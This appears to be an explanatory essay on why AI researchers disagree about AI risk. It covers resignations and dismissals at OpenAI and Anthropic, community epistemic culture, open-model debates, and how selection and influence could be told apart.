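Jacob Coxon gave up more by resigning. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years in total. On 8 September he announced in a post that he was leaving the industry, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares there would have started to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had only wanted money, he could have waited eight weeks to resign. He still has a financial interest in AI through his shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

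Coxon's accusation is mainly about incentives. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His warning concerns a danger that Anthropic's leaders discuss openly, whereas "whistleblower", the word Axios uses for him in its headline, usually describes someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing.

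Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, which noted that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two were in tension. But Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

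Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company and agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Neither salary nor level of alarm explains the difference. They seem to have disagreed about whether a worried employee can do more good by staying, which is the judgement Hirschman's theory is about. Coxon's exit also worked as a protest, which Hirschman calls voice. Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

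Many people who leave go to a competitor. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left in the few months up to August 2024. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic, as did Jan Leike, who complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever started his own company. Moves like these can reward the more careful employer with talent, but they can also leave the less careful one with fewer internal critics and make the new employer a stronger competitor in the race.

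Employees who left OpenAI also used to risk losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he resigned in 2024. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the threat. People who give up that much money, or expect to, are very unlikely to be expressing alarm for personal profit, but they may still be wrong about AI.

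### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Sometimes the employer decides who leaves. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers give different reasons.

OpenAI said in a statement to CBS News on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October, after the three had published a letter about their dismissals, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it concerned safety or speaking out. It gave no further details about what the researchers had done.

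ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

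Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule because it hinders a safety investigation, and a company might enforce that rule more eagerly against someone whose findings embarrass it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

Whoever is right, other staff can see that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs over sensitive information, but they can't see exactly where the line was. A cautious employee will stay well away from it. That is a problem for OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, because evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to employees.

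### Communities and their precedents

People also learn what to worry about from friends, colleagues and the websites they read. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this happens among people concerned about existential risk. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe.

They examined four parts of this culture: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice to work on it, win a prize for an essay and publish research that people on the forum discuss. Many of the founding ideas and much of the money came from effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher quoted by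 Scientific American, thinks more people are reconsidering whether that movement should set the agenda.

Most academic fields have their own conferences, funders and favourite questions, so this description doesn't show that AI safety researchers are mistaken. But community matters more when direct evidence is scarce. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people who estimate its dangers have to rely heavily on arguments and on one another's judgement of which arguments are good.

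Supporters of open models share a history of earlier disputes over software. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. It later relaxed the rules, and online shopping now depends on encryption. In 2001 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called the open-source operating system Linux "a cancer". Microsoft now uses Linux widely and hosts the Open Weights letter on its website. A programmer who remembers these episodes will probably be suspicious when a company or a government calls a piece of software too dangerous to share.

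Nobody can recall a model once it is published. This reassures people who compare AI with open-source software and think the main danger is a company or a government taking useful software away, but it frightens people who compare AI with pandemics and see a model as more like a virus.

The two communities overlap, and neither determines what its members think. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio came to fear that AI could cause human extinction, a risk LeCun dismisses. The three disagree even though they had similar training, knew the same research and had known one another for decades. Hinton and LeCun both spent years working for large technology companies.

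### Do groups change people, or attract them?

Suppose a survey finds that members of an AI safety group put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average, while similar people outside put it at 5%. The group may have persuaded its members (influence), or worried people may have joined it (selection). With invented numbers, the two possibilities look like this:

| | Estimate before joining | Estimate two years later |
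|---|---|---|
| Members, if selection explains the gap | 20% | 20% |
| Members, if influence explains the gap | 5% | 20% |
| People who never join | 5% | 5% |

A single survey shows only the last column, which is the same in both cases. Nearly all surveys of AI researchers are of this kind, so they can show that opinions cluster, as Field's did, but not how people ended up in each cluster.

Departures can create a similar illusion. If five of a company's ten researchers put the risk at 30% and the other five at 10%, the average is 20%. If three of the more worried researchers resign, the average falls to about 16%. A journalist might conclude that working there makes people complacent, although nobody has changed their mind.

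Tracking people from before they join a group would help show whether joining changes their views, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because people who are already becoming more worried for other reasons may then join. Many AI safety fellowships have more good applicants than places, so a better test would be for organisers to choose among those applicants by lottery. Researchers could then compare those who got in with those who didn't a few years later, and any lasting difference in their opinions would probably come from the fellowship.

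Company takeovers offer a rougher test. When Anthropic bought Bun, the tool's developers got an employer they hadn't applied to. If their views on AI risk moved towards those of their new colleagues, selection in hiring couldn't explain the change. Researchers would have to track anyone who quit, since those who disliked Anthropic's views might leave first.

The same distinction applies to money. Someone who works at an AI company and thinks AI is safe may have been swayed by the salary, or may have taken the job because they already thought so. Knowing when they formed the opinion can help separate the two. LeCun dismissed the danger long before he raised $1 billion for a new company, and Amodei worried about safety before Anthropic made him rich, so that money can't be where either opinion came from.

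Anthropic's stock market listing in November creates another opportunity to test whether money keeps people quiet. Many of its employees hold shares they will eventually be able to sell. If fear of losing money has kept some of them quiet, they should become more outspoken after they sell, while colleagues who joined too recently to sell should change less. Researchers would need to record what both groups say before the selling starts.
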